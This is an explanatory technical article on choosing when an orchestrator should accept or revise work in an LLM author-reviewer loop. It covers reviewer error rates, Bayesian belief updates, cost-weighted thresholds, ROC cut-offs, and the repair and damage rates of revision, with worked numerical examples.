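# When to accept work from a reviewed agent loop: setting the threshold when errors cost different amounts

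## The accept-or-revise decision and the errors a reviewer makes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often work in groups. In one common arrangement, called a review loop, one model produces a piece of work, such as a computer program or the answer to a question, and a second model checks it. A controlling program then uses the result of the check to decide whether to accept the work or send it back for revision. The models in the loop are called agents. The loop is meant to catch mistakes before they reach a user, but the checking model also makes mistakes. It approves some faulty work and rejects some correct work, and these two errors rarely do equal harm. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to set the minimum probability of correctness required to accept the work.

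The *author* is the agent that produces and revises the work. The *reviewer* is the agent or automatic check that judges the work; research papers also use the words verifier, critic, judge and grader. The *orchestrator* is the program or agent that turns the reviewer's output into an action.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a hotel guest's arrival and departure dates and returns the number of nights. The author submits a function that subtracts the first date from the second. For a guest who arrives on 3 May and leaves on 6 May, it correctly returns three.

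The reviewer then reads the task and the code and gives a verdict, a score or a list of objections, normally without an answer key. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) ran such a loop on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the proposed solution but never the reference answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique.

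The orchestrator now has four options. It can accept the work, which then leaves the loop. It can ask for a revision, sending the author its code and the objections. It can discard the code and request a fresh attempt from the task alone. Or it can give up.

Working systems offer some or all of these options. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, which documents a commercial review loop, describes a separate grader that checks the work against a written rubric. A result of "satisfied" ends the loop, "needs revision" starts another round, and "failed" means that the rubric does not fit the work. The default limit is three rounds, and the user can set it as high as twenty. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post on harness design for long-running applications describes a loop for designing web pages in which, after each evaluation, the author could refine the current design or start over with an entirely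 different one.

In practice, giving up can amount to acceptance. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair a power-grid simulation that has stopped producing a solution, allows its orchestrator one request for revision. If the orchestrator asks for a second, the loop ends and the latest proposal goes through, even though it has just failed a review.

A reviewer may also fail to return a verdict. Tanveer counted empty or unreadable text from a reviewer as an acceptance, and for one of the three reviewers this happened on 16 percent of the problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends marking a check as "indeterminate" when it cannot be shown to have run on the work in question, and then repeating it. That seems better, because a check that never ran gives no information about the code, and recording it as "accept" or "revise" distorts any later estimate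 of how often the reviewer errs.

### Correct or defective, approved or rejected

Work is either correct or defective, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, which gives four cases. In the running example, whose numbers are invented but plausible, an author makes 100 submissions, of which 70 are correct.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 56 | 14 (false rejections) | 70 |
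| Defective work | 9 (false acceptances) | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of work that is correct before review, here 0.70. It depends on the author and the difficulty of the tasks, not on the reviewer. Wu, Shen and colleagues measured the same figure for a small model's first answers to school mathematics problems in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026). On Tanveer's harder problems, it was 0.52.

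The reviewer's *false rejection rate*, p_r, is the share of correct work that it rejects, here 14 of 70, or 0.2. Its *false acceptance rate*, p_a, is the share of defective work that it approves, here 9 of 30, or 0.3. The notation comes from *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided here because papers use it in opposite senses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses it for faulty code that the reviewer passed, while *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses it for good work that the reviewer marked down.

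A single number, Youden's J, summarises how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of work apart:

J = 1 − p_a − p_r

In the example, J is 0.5, which is the approval rate for correct work (0.8) minus the approval rate for defective work (0.3). When J is zero, the reviewer approves correct and defective work equally often, so its verdict doesn't help distinguish them. A reviewer that approves everything never rejects correct work, but its J is zero. Tanveer's weakest reviewer came close to this, with two rejections in 100 problems and a J of about 0.04.

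What the orchestrator needs, though, is the probability that the particular piece of work in hand is correct, given everything observed so far. This is the *belief*, b. Before any review it equals the base rate. A verdict changes it by Bayes' rule:

after approval: b(1 − p_r) / [b(1 − p_r) + (1 − b)p_a] = 0.56 / 0.65 = 0.86

after rejection: b·p_r / [b·p_r + (1 − b)(1 − p_a)] = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

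Counting from the table gives the same answers: 56 of the 65 approved pieces are correct, and so are 14 of the 35 rejected ones. A rejection from this reviewer is therefore fairly weak evidence of a defect. The orchestrator accepts a piece when its belief that the piece is correct exceeds the *acceptance threshold*, which should depend on what each error costs. With one review and a yes-or-no verdict, the orchestrator follows the reviewer at any threshold between 0.40 and 0.86. It overrules a verdict only if the threshold is outside that range.

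The nine false acceptances can be expressed as three different percentages, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. They are 30 percent of the defective work (p_a), 9 percent of all submissions, and 13.8 percent of the accepted work, the rate that users of the loop's output experience. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the overall probability, here 9 percent, from the conditional rate, p_a, since a reviewer can look safe merely because the author it reviews seldom errs.

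Measured tables can look much worse than the running example. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, had a reviewer check 229 simulated retail customer-service jobs after the agent had finished. The reviewer rejected 16 of the 92 correct jobs, or 17 percent. It rejected 83 of the 137 defective jobs and let 54 stand, including six that the agent had never declared complete. Counting all 54 as approvals, J is about 0.43, not far below the running example. Yet the belief after approval is only 0.58, against 0.86 in the example. Most of the difference comes from the base rate of 0.40, since approval from an equally discerning reviewer justifies less confidence when the agent is right less often.

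J also doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer tends to make. When Tanveer's author model reviewed its own answers, it caught 85 percent of the wrong ones and rejected 35 percent of the right ones, for a J of about 0.51. A reviewer from a different model family caught 56 percent and rejected 2 percent, for a J of about 0.54. The two scores are nearly the same, but an operator worried mainly about defects would choose self-review, while one worried mainly about needless rework would choose the other reviewer.

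### What each error costs

The loss from a false acceptance is the *shipped defect*. Suppose the author of the hotel function had subtracted only the day of the month. The function would still return three for a stay from 3 to 6 May, but it would return minus 28 for a stay from 30 May to 2 June. A reviewer that tried only one example within a single month would approve the code, and the hotel's billing would go wrong at the end of May.

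The same approval may also cause a *premature stop*, when the loop ends with the work still defective and another round would have been worth running. The two losses overlap but are not identical. If the author could never have fixed the fault, the defect ships but the stop was not premature. A premature stop can also occur without an approval, when the loop reaches its limit on rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) points out that a fixed limit runs too long on easy questions and cuts off hard ones. The value of the missed repair is the chance that it would have avoided the defect, so an operator who counts the full loss from the defect and then adds a penalty for stopping early counts part of the same harm twice.

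Rejecting work also has drawbacks. Suppose the reviewer objects to the correct hotel function, claiming that it leaves out the last day. This is a *spurious objection*, a complaint about a fault that the work does not have, and this type is common. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In about 13 percent, the model alleged a boundary mistake like this one, and in 14 percent it invented a requirement that was not in the task. In nearly half, it claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong.

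The loss depends on how the author responds. If it resubmits the code unchanged, the loss is a *wasted revision cycle*, one more round of writing and reviewing. If it complies and adds one to the result, the function charges a three-night guest for four nights, and the loss is *correct work damaged to meet a spurious objection*. Both happened in Tanveer's self-review condition. Of 18 correct answers that the reviewer rejected, the author returned 15 unchanged and altered the other three, all of which became wrong. In one of them, the answer was 17, the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem about circles in a triangle, and the author changed the answer to 7. The rate of damage was low more because the author usually kept its answer than because the reviewer judged well, and a more compliant author would have damaged many more of the 18 answers.

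Revision cycles can also be wasted after a justified rejection, if the author fails to find the fault or if no revision could meet the objection. *VReAct* (2026) gives an example of an objection that no revision could meet. A plan reviewer rejected all five plans it saw because they did not guarantee what a later search would return. No plan can guarantee that, so new plans could not help, and the system fell back to working without one.

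After a false rejection, the loop continues, so the author may resubmit the work unchanged and the reviewer may approve it on a second look. If the two reviews in the running example were independent, correct work that the author left unchanged would be rejected both times only 4 percent of the time. A false acceptance ends the loop, so the loop can no longer correct the error. If the accepted work is one step in a longer chain, as in the model that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the error carries forward into everything built on it.

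Doubt alone is not enough reason for the orchestrator to reject work, because each further round exposes correct work to damage and gives defective work another chance of being approved. Under the same assumption of independence, a defect that the author never repairs has a 51 percent chance of approval within two reviews. The errors can also combine, so that the reviewer rejects correct work, the author spoils it, and the reviewer then approves the spoiled version. Wu and colleagues counted such sequences in 500 stress-test runs that forced a repair at every round. In 55 percent of the runs, a correct answer became incorrect at some point, and the reviewer's majority vote then approved 24 percent of those damaging repairs. Zhang and colleagues note that a rejection at the end also does not undo actions the agent has already taken outside the loop, such as issuing refunds or cancelling orders.

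### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models of the loop show which quantities the threshold depends on and how. Their conclusions are exact under their assumptions, which are strong. Wu and colleagues, for instance, assume that repeated reviews of the same work are independent given its true state, and that error rates are stable over neighbouring rounds. These models cannot supply the error rates.

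Those require experiments. The cleanest experiments give a reviewer fixed work whose correctness the experimenters already know. Jin and Chen used more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, so they could measure p_a and p_r directly. But half of the work was defective by design, so the base rate was artificial, and no author acted on the objections. Experiments on whole loops include revision, so they can record how often it repairs defective work and how often it damages correct work. The better ones hold the drafts constant. Tanveer gave every reviewer the same first answers, and Shrivastava generated each sequence of drafts once and then applied every stopping rule to it, so that differences in the outcome came from the rule and not from chance differences between drafts. Their results are specific to the combination of author, reviewer and task.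 Tanveer's study had one author, a single round of revision and 100 problems with numerical answers.

An operator will usually need local data too, because error rates measured on one kind of task often don't hold for another. When Zhang and colleagues moved their reviewer setup from retail jobs to airline bookings, it still caught 61 percent of the defective work, but its false rejection rate rose from 17 to 41 percent, though the airline rate is based on only 17 correct jobs. The operator can check a published rate against a sample of their own cases with known answers, but a small sample will give only a rough estimate.

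Observing loops in use, on real tasks and over long runs, reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. In early runs of Anthropic's coding loop, its engineer watched the reviewer find real problems, decide they were minor, and approve the work anyway. This shows that false acceptances can happen this way, but not how often, because nobody had independently checked which of the approved work was sound.

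## Theory of a single verdict: the cost-weighted threshold

In the simplest case, the orchestrator has one piece of work, a belief b that it is correct, and one final choice between accepting and rejecting. Let C_FA be the extra loss from accepting a defective piece instead of rejecting it, and C_FR the extra loss from rejecting a correct piece instead of accepting it. Acceptance is a mistake with probability 1 − b, so its expected loss is (1 − b)·C_FA. Rejection is a mistake with probability b, so its expected loss is b·C_FR. The orchestrator should accept when the first is smaller:

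(1 − b)·C_FA < b·C_FR

which rearranges to

b > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a reviewer instead reports the probability that the work will fail, 1 − b, the equivalent rule is to reject the work when that probability reaches C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR). *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to code review. This threshold and the acceptance threshold add up to one, so the two forms always give the same decision.

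| C_FA : C_FR | Accept when b exceeds | Reject when failure probability reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

When a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection, the orchestrator rejects work that is 90 percent likely to be correct. This rule is ordinary decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets it out for machine learning with a similar example, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The comparison between the estimated probability and the threshold belongs in the orchestrator's code, not the reviewer's prompt, because models can change their probability estimates when shown the costs.

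### Setting the two costs

Only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so an operator doesn't need to price a defect in dollars. They can judge, for example, that one shipped defect is about as bad as five needless rejections.

Measuring the costs from different baselines is an easy way to get the ratio wrong. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table of a well-known German loan dataset. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer is good or bad, so both refusals must have the same cost.

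The same mistake is easy to make in a review loop. Suppose a shipped defect costs 2, a round of revision costs 1, and revision always fixes a defect. Rejecting defective work uses up a round, so accepting it costs only 1 more than rejecting it. C_FA and C_FR are therefore both 1, and the right threshold is 0.50. Setting C_FA to 2 leaves out the cost of that round and gives a threshold of 0.67. When a defect costs 10, the same mistake hardly matters because it raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.91.

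The costs of errors can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it, while refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $20 payment if it is at least 66 percent likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96 percent likely to be. A software team could set a higher threshold for changes to its billing code than for changes to an internal report.

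### Choosing a cut-off for a score

When a reviewer gives a score, the orchestrator can compare it directly with the threshold if the score is a reliable probability, meaning that about 80 percent of the pieces scored 0.8 are correct. Scores are often not reliable in this sense. Elkan describes classifiers that rank cases in roughly the right order but give probabilities too close to zero or one, and recommends finding the cut-off for these by experiment.

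That requires a sample of work already known to be correct or defective. Suppose the reviewer in the running example scores work from 0 to 10, and its "approve" verdict meant a score of 5 or more. The table shows invented results for several cut-offs. The losses are for 100 submissions, 70 of them correct, and each false rejection counts as a loss of 1.

| Accept at | Correct work approved | Defective work approved | Loss at 1 : 1 | Loss at 5 : 1 | Loss at 10 : 1 |
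|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 35% | 5% | 47 | 53 | 60.5 |
| 7 or more | 60% | 15% | 32.5 | 50.5 | 73 |
| 5 or more | 80% | 30% | 23 | 59 | 104 |
| 3 or more | 95% | 60% | 21.5 | 93.5 | 183.5 |
| Any score | 100% | 100% | 30 | 150 | 300 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best cut-off is 3 when the two errors cost the same, 7 when the cost ratio is 5 to 1 and 9 when it is 10 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows why. It plots the share of defective work approved, p_a, on the horizontal axis and the share of correct work approved, 1 − p_r, on the vertical axis. Each cut-off is a point on the graph. The strictest is at the bottom left, and lowering the cut-off moves the point up and to the right.

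Lowering the cut-off from 9 to 7 approves another 25 percent of the correct work and another 10 percent of the defective work, so the slope of that stretch is 2.5. In numbers of submissions, it saves 17.5 false rejections and adds 3 false acceptances. The change is worth making if a false acceptance costs less than about 5.8 times as much as a false rejection. In general, the operator should keep lowering the cut-off while the slope is steeper than

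(share defective × C_FA) / (share correct × C_FR)

On a smooth curve, the best point is where the slope equals this figure. In the example, it is 0.43 at equal costs, 2.1 at 5 to 1 and 4.3 at 10 to 1. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive the same formula for any classifier, and it takes this form when correct work is the "positive" class. A team that treats its reviewer as a defect detector may instead plot defects caught against correct work rejected, which makes the target slope the reciprocal. Using the wrong version would make the loop more lenient when defects are costly.

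The slope rule and the belief threshold give the same result. In the example, a piece that scores 7 or 8 has an 85 percent chance of being correct, just above the 83 percent threshold for a 5 to 1 cost ratio. A piece that scores 5 or 6 has a 76 percent chance, which is below the threshold.

Developers often choose the cut-off that gives the highest J or the highest accuracy. Either choice assumes a particular cost ratio. J is highest where the slope is 1, which is the best point only if C_FA/C_FR equals the share of correct work divided by the share of defective work. In the example that ratio is 70/30, or 2.3, and J is highest at a cut-off of 5, which is not the best choice in any of the three cost columns. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, makes the same criticism of the index's use in medical tests. Smits shows that J treats the two errors as equally undesirable,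 as Youden had described it, only when half the patients are ill. If a quarter are ill, maximising J counts one missed patient as equal to three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, it counts one false alarm as equal to three missed patients.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so maximising it is right when the costs are equal and the test sample has the same base rate as the real work. Benchmarks often have a different base rate. On a benchmark where half the work is defective, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the most accurate cut-off also has the highest J. A team that picked its cut-off this way and then applied it to work that is 70 percent correct would be treating one accepted defect as being as bad as 2.3 false rejections, probably without knowing it.

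If the operator is unsure of the costs, the curve can still narrow the options. Provost and Fawcett plot the available classifiers on one graph and draw the tightest outward-bulging boundary around them. A classifier inside the boundary is never the best choice, whatever the costs and base rate. Two reviewers on the boundary will suit different costs. Of the two reviewers with nearly equal J in Tanveer's experiment, the self-reviewer gives the lower loss once a false acceptance costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a false rejection. Above about 4.7 times, rejecting everything would give a lower loss than using either reviewer.

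### When a yes-or-no verdict can change the decision

A reviewer that only approves or rejects gives a single point on the curve, so there is no cut-off to choose. The orchestrator can follow the verdict, accept everything or reject everything. Write R for C_FA/C_FR. In the running example, with 14 false rejections and 9 false acceptances in 100 submissions, the losses are:

- follow the verdict: 14 + 9R
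- accept everything: 30R
- reject everything: 70

Following the verdict is better than accepting everything when R is above 14/21 (about 0.67), and better than rejecting everything when R is below 56/9 (about 6.2). These limits are the two beliefs from the previous section written as odds, 0.40 after a rejection and 0.86 after an approval. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) obtains the equivalent limits for a medical test that costs nothing.

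Below 0.67, the orchestrator should accept even work that the reviewer rejects. Above 6.2, it should reject even work that the reviewer approves. In both cases the verdict doesn't affect the action, so there is no reason to run the review. In the second case, this reviewer's approval is not enough evidence to release the work, so the operator needs a better reviewer, a better author or a human check.

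The range also helps an operator who knows the costs only roughly. An operator who believes a defect is between two and five times as bad as a false rejection doesn't need a more exact figure, because the best action is the same for every ratio in between.

Following the verdict saves the most in the middle of the range. Compared with the better of the two blanket policies, it saves 7 units of loss per 100 submissions at equal costs and 11 at 5 to 1. The saving peaks at 35 when R is 2.3, where accepting everything and rejecting everything would lose the same amount. This peak equals the number of correct submissions times J times C_FR, in line with Böttcher and Felder's general result. J is therefore useful as a measure of the most a verdict could save under the most favourable costs. When J is zero, the range shrinks to nothing.

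The range of R in which a verdict can affect the decision can be much narrower for reviewers in experiments than for the one in the example. In the code-review study by Kudum and colleagues, a separate model labelled each proposed code change with a warning or an all-clear. On the test set, it flagged 54.5 percent of the failing changes and cleared 65 percent of the passing ones. Half the changes were failing, so the label on its own can affect the decision only when R is between about 0.64 and 1.4. The retail reviewer described earlier also has an upper limit of about 1.4.

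A higher base rate of correct work moves the range up. If the code-change labels had the same error rates on work that was 90 percent correct, the range would be about 5.8 to 13. With a better author, the reviewer's approval is usable at higher defect costs, but its rejections are also easier to overrule when those costs are fairly low.

A score can remain useful when a verdict does not, because the verdict merges the strongest approvals with the marginal ones. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1 in the table above, following the verdict costs 104, rejecting everything costs 70, and accepting only scores of 9 or more costs 60.5. But a score does not always help. Kudum and colleagues also tested systems that combined continuous scores and applied the 10 to 1 threshold in code, and these systems rejected all 400 test changes. None of the scores separated good changes from bad ones well enough to justify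 an approval at that ratio.

### When another review is worth buying

The orchestrator may be able to postpone the decision and get more information. C. K. Chow analysed a version of this choice in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Researchers call this the "reject option", but "abstaining" is clearer here because "reject" could be mistaken for turning the work down.

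Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the rule in modern form. If either error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, with c below one half, the system should abstain whenever its belief is between c and 1 − c. They also derive this from the ordinary threshold rule. The system decides twice, with thresholds of c and 1 − c, and abstains if the answers differ.

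When the two errors have different costs, the same reasoning gives two unevenly placed thresholds. If abstaining costs k, the orchestrator should accept when b is above 1 − k/C_FA, reject when b is below k/C_FR, and abstain in between. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, states the condition for there to be any such middle region:

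k < C_FA·C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

Suppose abstaining means asking a human expert who is always right, at a price of k. With C_FA at 5 and C_FR at 1, consulting the expert is worthwhile only if k is below 0.83. If k is 0.5, the orchestrator should consult the expert when its belief that the work is correct is between 0.50 and 0.90. That range includes its belief about the work the reviewer approved in the running example. The limit on k never rises above C_FR, however expensive defects become, because the orchestrator can always reject the work instead.

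Chow's fixed cost doesn't describe a second AI reviewer well, because the reviewer can be wrong. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) offers a closer model, in which a doctor can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or first order an imperfect test. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the result can change the decision to treat.

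The threshold can shift a lot when one kind of error becomes more harmful. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from a study of tuberculosis in patients with HIV, which inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable hospital patient, the choices implied treating once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80 percent, and a rapid molecular test was useful when that probability was between 8 and 97 percent. For an unstable patient, for whom a missed case is more dangerous, the treatment threshold was 3.4 percent and the test was useful only up to 23 percent. Above that, even a negative result would leave the probability high enough to treat.

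To apply this to the loop, read "treat" as "accept" and "has the disease" as "is correct". Suppose the orchestrator can buy one more review with the same error rates as the first, and that the two reviews err independently. The review can change the decision only if the current belief is within these limits:

| C_FA : C_FR | Another review is useful when b is between | After an approval (b = 0.86) | After a rejection (b = 0.40) |
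|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.27 and 0.78 | Accept now | Review again |
| 5 : 1 | 0.65 and 0.95 | Review again | Reject now |

A second review is worth getting after a rejection when the two errors cost the same, and after an approval when the cost ratio is 5 to 1. These limits assume that the review is free, and any charge brings them closer together. At 5 to 1, accepting the approved work immediately has an expected loss of 0.69, while following a second verdict has an expected loss of 0.38. The second review is therefore worth buying at any price below 0.31, about a third of the cost of a false rejection. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same defects as the first, its approval adds less information and the review is worth less.

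The tuberculosis research also suggests that people are poor at naming a threshold directly. In one study reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, 28 health workers in Rwanda put their treatment threshold at 52.5 percent. A calculation from their own estimates of the harms gave 2.8 percent, or 11.9 percent when it included cost and the regret they would feel over a wrong treatment. The health workers weren't necessarily mistaken, since the formula may have left out things that mattered to them. But an operator who sets an acceptance threshold by feel should at least work out the cost ratio it implies. For example, a threshold of 0.95 implies that one shipped defect is as bad as 19 false rejections.

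### Why the cost of a rejection is not fixed

All of these rules assume that the operator can specify C_FR in advance. That is reasonable for a bank that refuses a payment, because the refusal ends the matter. In a review loop, the author can respond to a rejection, so the cost of the rejection depends on what the author does next.

In the earlier case, a shipped defect costs 10, a round of revision costs 1, and revision always fixes defective work. If the author resubmits correct work unchanged and the orchestrator then accepts it, a false rejection costs 1 and the threshold is 0.90. If the author spoils one correct piece in five and the spoiled version ships, a false rejection costs 3 on average and the threshold falls to 0.75. The reviewer and the cost of a defect are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot set the threshold from them alone.

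## Theory of a loop in which rejection triggers a revision

To work out what a rejection costs, the orchestrator needs to know how often a revision repairs defective work and how often it spoils correct work. Wu and colleagues add these two rates to the reviewer's error rates, p_a and p_r, so their model of the loop has four parameters. The two new ones are:

- the *repair rate*, α, which is the probability that one revision turns defective work into correct work
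- the *damage rate*, β, which is the probability that one revision turns correct work into defective work

### How the belief changes over a round

A verdict changes the belief b but not the work. The update again follows Bayes' rule and is simplest in odds, b/(1 − b). An approval multiplies the odds by (1 − p_r)/p_a, and a rejection multiplies them by p_r/(1 − p_a). For the reviewer in the running example, these factors are about 2.7 and 0.29.

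A revision changes the work itself. Correct work stays correct with probability 1 − β, and defective work becomes correct with probability α. Before anyone reviews the new version, the belief is therefore:

b' = (1 − β)b + α(1 − b)

Suppose the author in the running example has a repair rate of 0.4 and a damage rate of 0.1. After the first rejection the belief is 0.40, and the revision raises it to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.60. A second review moves it to 0.80 if the reviewer approves the new version and to 0.30 if the reviewer rejects it.

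Of the 100 submissions, the reviewer rejects 35, of which 14 are correct and 21 are defective. On average, revision spoils 1.4 of the correct ones and repairs 8.4 of the defective ones, so 60 percent of the revised submissions are correct. The reviewer then approves 21 of the revised submissions, including 16.8 correct ones, and rejects the other 14, including 4.2 correct ones.

A piece approved in the second round is less likely to be correct than one approved in the first (0.80 against 0.86), because 60 percent of the revised pieces are correct, compared with 70 percent of the first drafts.

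This calculation treats all defective work as equally repairable. Wu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly: once it is known whether a piece is correct, its earlier verdicts don't help predict how a revision will turn out. But a piece that has failed three reviews probably has a fault that is harder to fix than one that has failed once, so the prediction is likely to be too optimistic in later rounds.

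### The break-even belief

Subtracting the old belief from the new one gives the gain from one more revision:

b' − b = (1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the chance that the revision repairs a defect, and the second is the chance that it spoils correct work. The two are equal when

b = α / (α + β)

A revision makes the work more likely to be correct if the current belief is below this break-even value, and less likely if it is above. In the example the break-even belief is 0.80, so the orchestrator should revise after the first rejection (0.40) and accept after the first approval (0.86).

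The condition for a gain can also be written as α/β > b/(1 − b), which is harder to meet when more of the work is already correct. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate if 75 percent of the work is correct, and more than 19 times if 95 percent is. At 95 percent, a step that damages over 5.3 percent of correct work therefore makes the work worse overall, even if it repairs every defect. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that answer most questions correctly at the first attempt. If a team upgrades its author and leaves the revision step unchanged, a step that used to help may now do harm.

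The reviewer's error rates affect the decision only by changing the belief; they do not appear in the break-even formula. If the reviewer in the example erred 10 percent of the time in each direction, the belief would be 0.21 instead of 0.40 after a rejection and 0.95 instead of 0.86 after an approval, but the break-even point would still be 0.80. If the reviewer's J were zero, the belief would stay at the base rate of 0.70 after either verdict. Since that is below 0.80, the orchestrator should then revise every piece once, including the approved ones.

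A good reviewer can therefore help the orchestrator avoid using a harmful revision step on correct work, but it can't make the step itself safe. Wu and colleagues measured break-even beliefs of 0.95 and 0.29 for the same small model on the same kind of mathematics problem. The lower figure came from a stress test that altered the problem statement the author saw. With a belief of 0.70, the orchestrator would request a revision in the first case and accept the work in the second.

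In a real loop, the reviewer and author are less separate, because the author reads the reviewer's objections. A misleading objection could lower the repair rate or raise the damage rate, and either change would move the break-even point. Reitich's experiments show how sensitive these rates are to what the author reads. A model asked to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests broke 28 of them. When the request also included material produced by another model, with everything else unchanged, it broke 100, so the damage rate rose from 8 to 28 percent. If the repair rate had been 0.4 in both conditions, the break-even belief would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.59. An operator who changes the reviewer, or the form of its objections, should measure α and β again.

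### Adding the costs

The break-even belief ignores money. Let L be the loss from a shipped defect and c the cost of one cycle, covering both the revision and the review that follows it. Accepting the work now has an expected loss of L(1 − b). Revising it once and then accepting the result has an expected loss of c + L(1 − b'). The orchestrator should revise when the second is smaller, which happens when

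L[(1 − b)α − bβ] > c

This is the single-verdict rule from the previous section with particular values for the two costs, as some elementary algebra shows. If the work is defective, accepting it loses L, while revising it loses c and still ships a defect with probability 1 − α. Accepting therefore costs αL − c more than revising, and this is C_FA. If the work is correct, accepting it loses nothing, while revising it loses c and ships a new defect with probability β. C_FR is therefore βL + c. The cost ratio is

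C_FA / C_FR = (αL − c) / (βL + c)

and the acceptance threshold is (αL − c) / [(α + β)L].

Suppose a shipped defect costs 50 times as much as a cycle, so L is 50 and c is 1. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, C_FA is 19 and C_FR is 6. The ratio of C_FA to C_FR is about 3, much lower than the ratio of L to c, which is 50. The threshold is 0.76.

An operator who used the ratio of 50 would set the threshold at 0.98 and send back even work the reviewer had approved. Revising that work would lower the probability that it is correct from 0.86 to 0.83. The expected loss on each piece would rise from 6.9 to 9.5, partly because of the extra revision cycle and partly because of this lower probability.

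The table shows how the threshold depends on the price of a defect, with the same author and a cycle cost of 1.

| Loss from a shipped defect (L) | Cost ratio | Accept when b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

When L is below 2.5, a revision costs more than it could save, so the orchestrator should accept everything. As L grows, the cost ratio approaches α/β, which is 4, and the threshold approaches the break-even belief of 0.80. No increase in L can push it higher, because a revision can introduce a defect as costly as the one it is meant to remove. Raising L from 50 to 1,000 raises the threshold by only 0.04, while cutting the damage rate from 0.1 to 0.02 with L at 50 raises it by 0.14, to 0.90.

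Wu and colleagues give the threshold in a slightly different form, (α − τ)/(α + β), where τ is the smallest increase in the probability of correctness that justifies a revision. Setting τ to c/L gives the monetary version. In their experiments they set τ to zero, so they treated cycles as free.

Suppose the author is worse at revising, with a repair rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.3. The reviewer and the first drafts are the same as before, so the belief after a rejection is still 0.40. After a revision it is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.40, so it hasn't changed. Of the 35 rejected pieces, the author repairs 4.2 and spoils 4.2. The orchestrator has run 35 revision cycles, and 70 of the 100 pieces are correct, the same number as before the revisions.

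The reviewer's rejection is still informative here, since 60 percent of the rejected work is defective. But the orchestrator can't use that information if its only alternative to accepting the work is one revision by this author. With L at 50 the threshold is 0.36, so the orchestrator should accept the rejected work as it stands.

### The value of later rounds

The rule so far compares accepting the work now with revising it once and then accepting whatever comes back. Wu and colleagues state that their rule covers only a single revision. It doesn't account for the fact that the orchestrator will see another verdict after the revision and can respond by revising again or giving up.

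Dynamic programming includes these possibilities by starting from the last permitted round and working backwards. Let V_n(b) be the lowest expected loss when the belief is b and n more revisions are allowed, and let G be the cost of giving up, for example by discarding the work and handing the task to a person. When no revisions remain, the orchestrator can only accept or give up, so V_0(b) is the smaller of L(1 − b) and G. With revisions remaining, V_n(b) is the smallest of three quantities:

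- accept: L(1 − b)
- give up: G
- revise: c + P(approve)·V_(n−1)(belief after approval) + P(reject)·V_(n−1)(belief after rejection)

The last line uses the probabilities and beliefs for the revised version. The table gives the results for the running example just after the first rejection, with L at 50, c at 1, α at 0.4 and β at 0.1. In the right-hand column, the orchestrator can hand the task to a person at a cost of 15.

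| Revisions still allowed | Lowest expected loss, giving up not possible | Lowest expected loss, giving up costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 10.4 |

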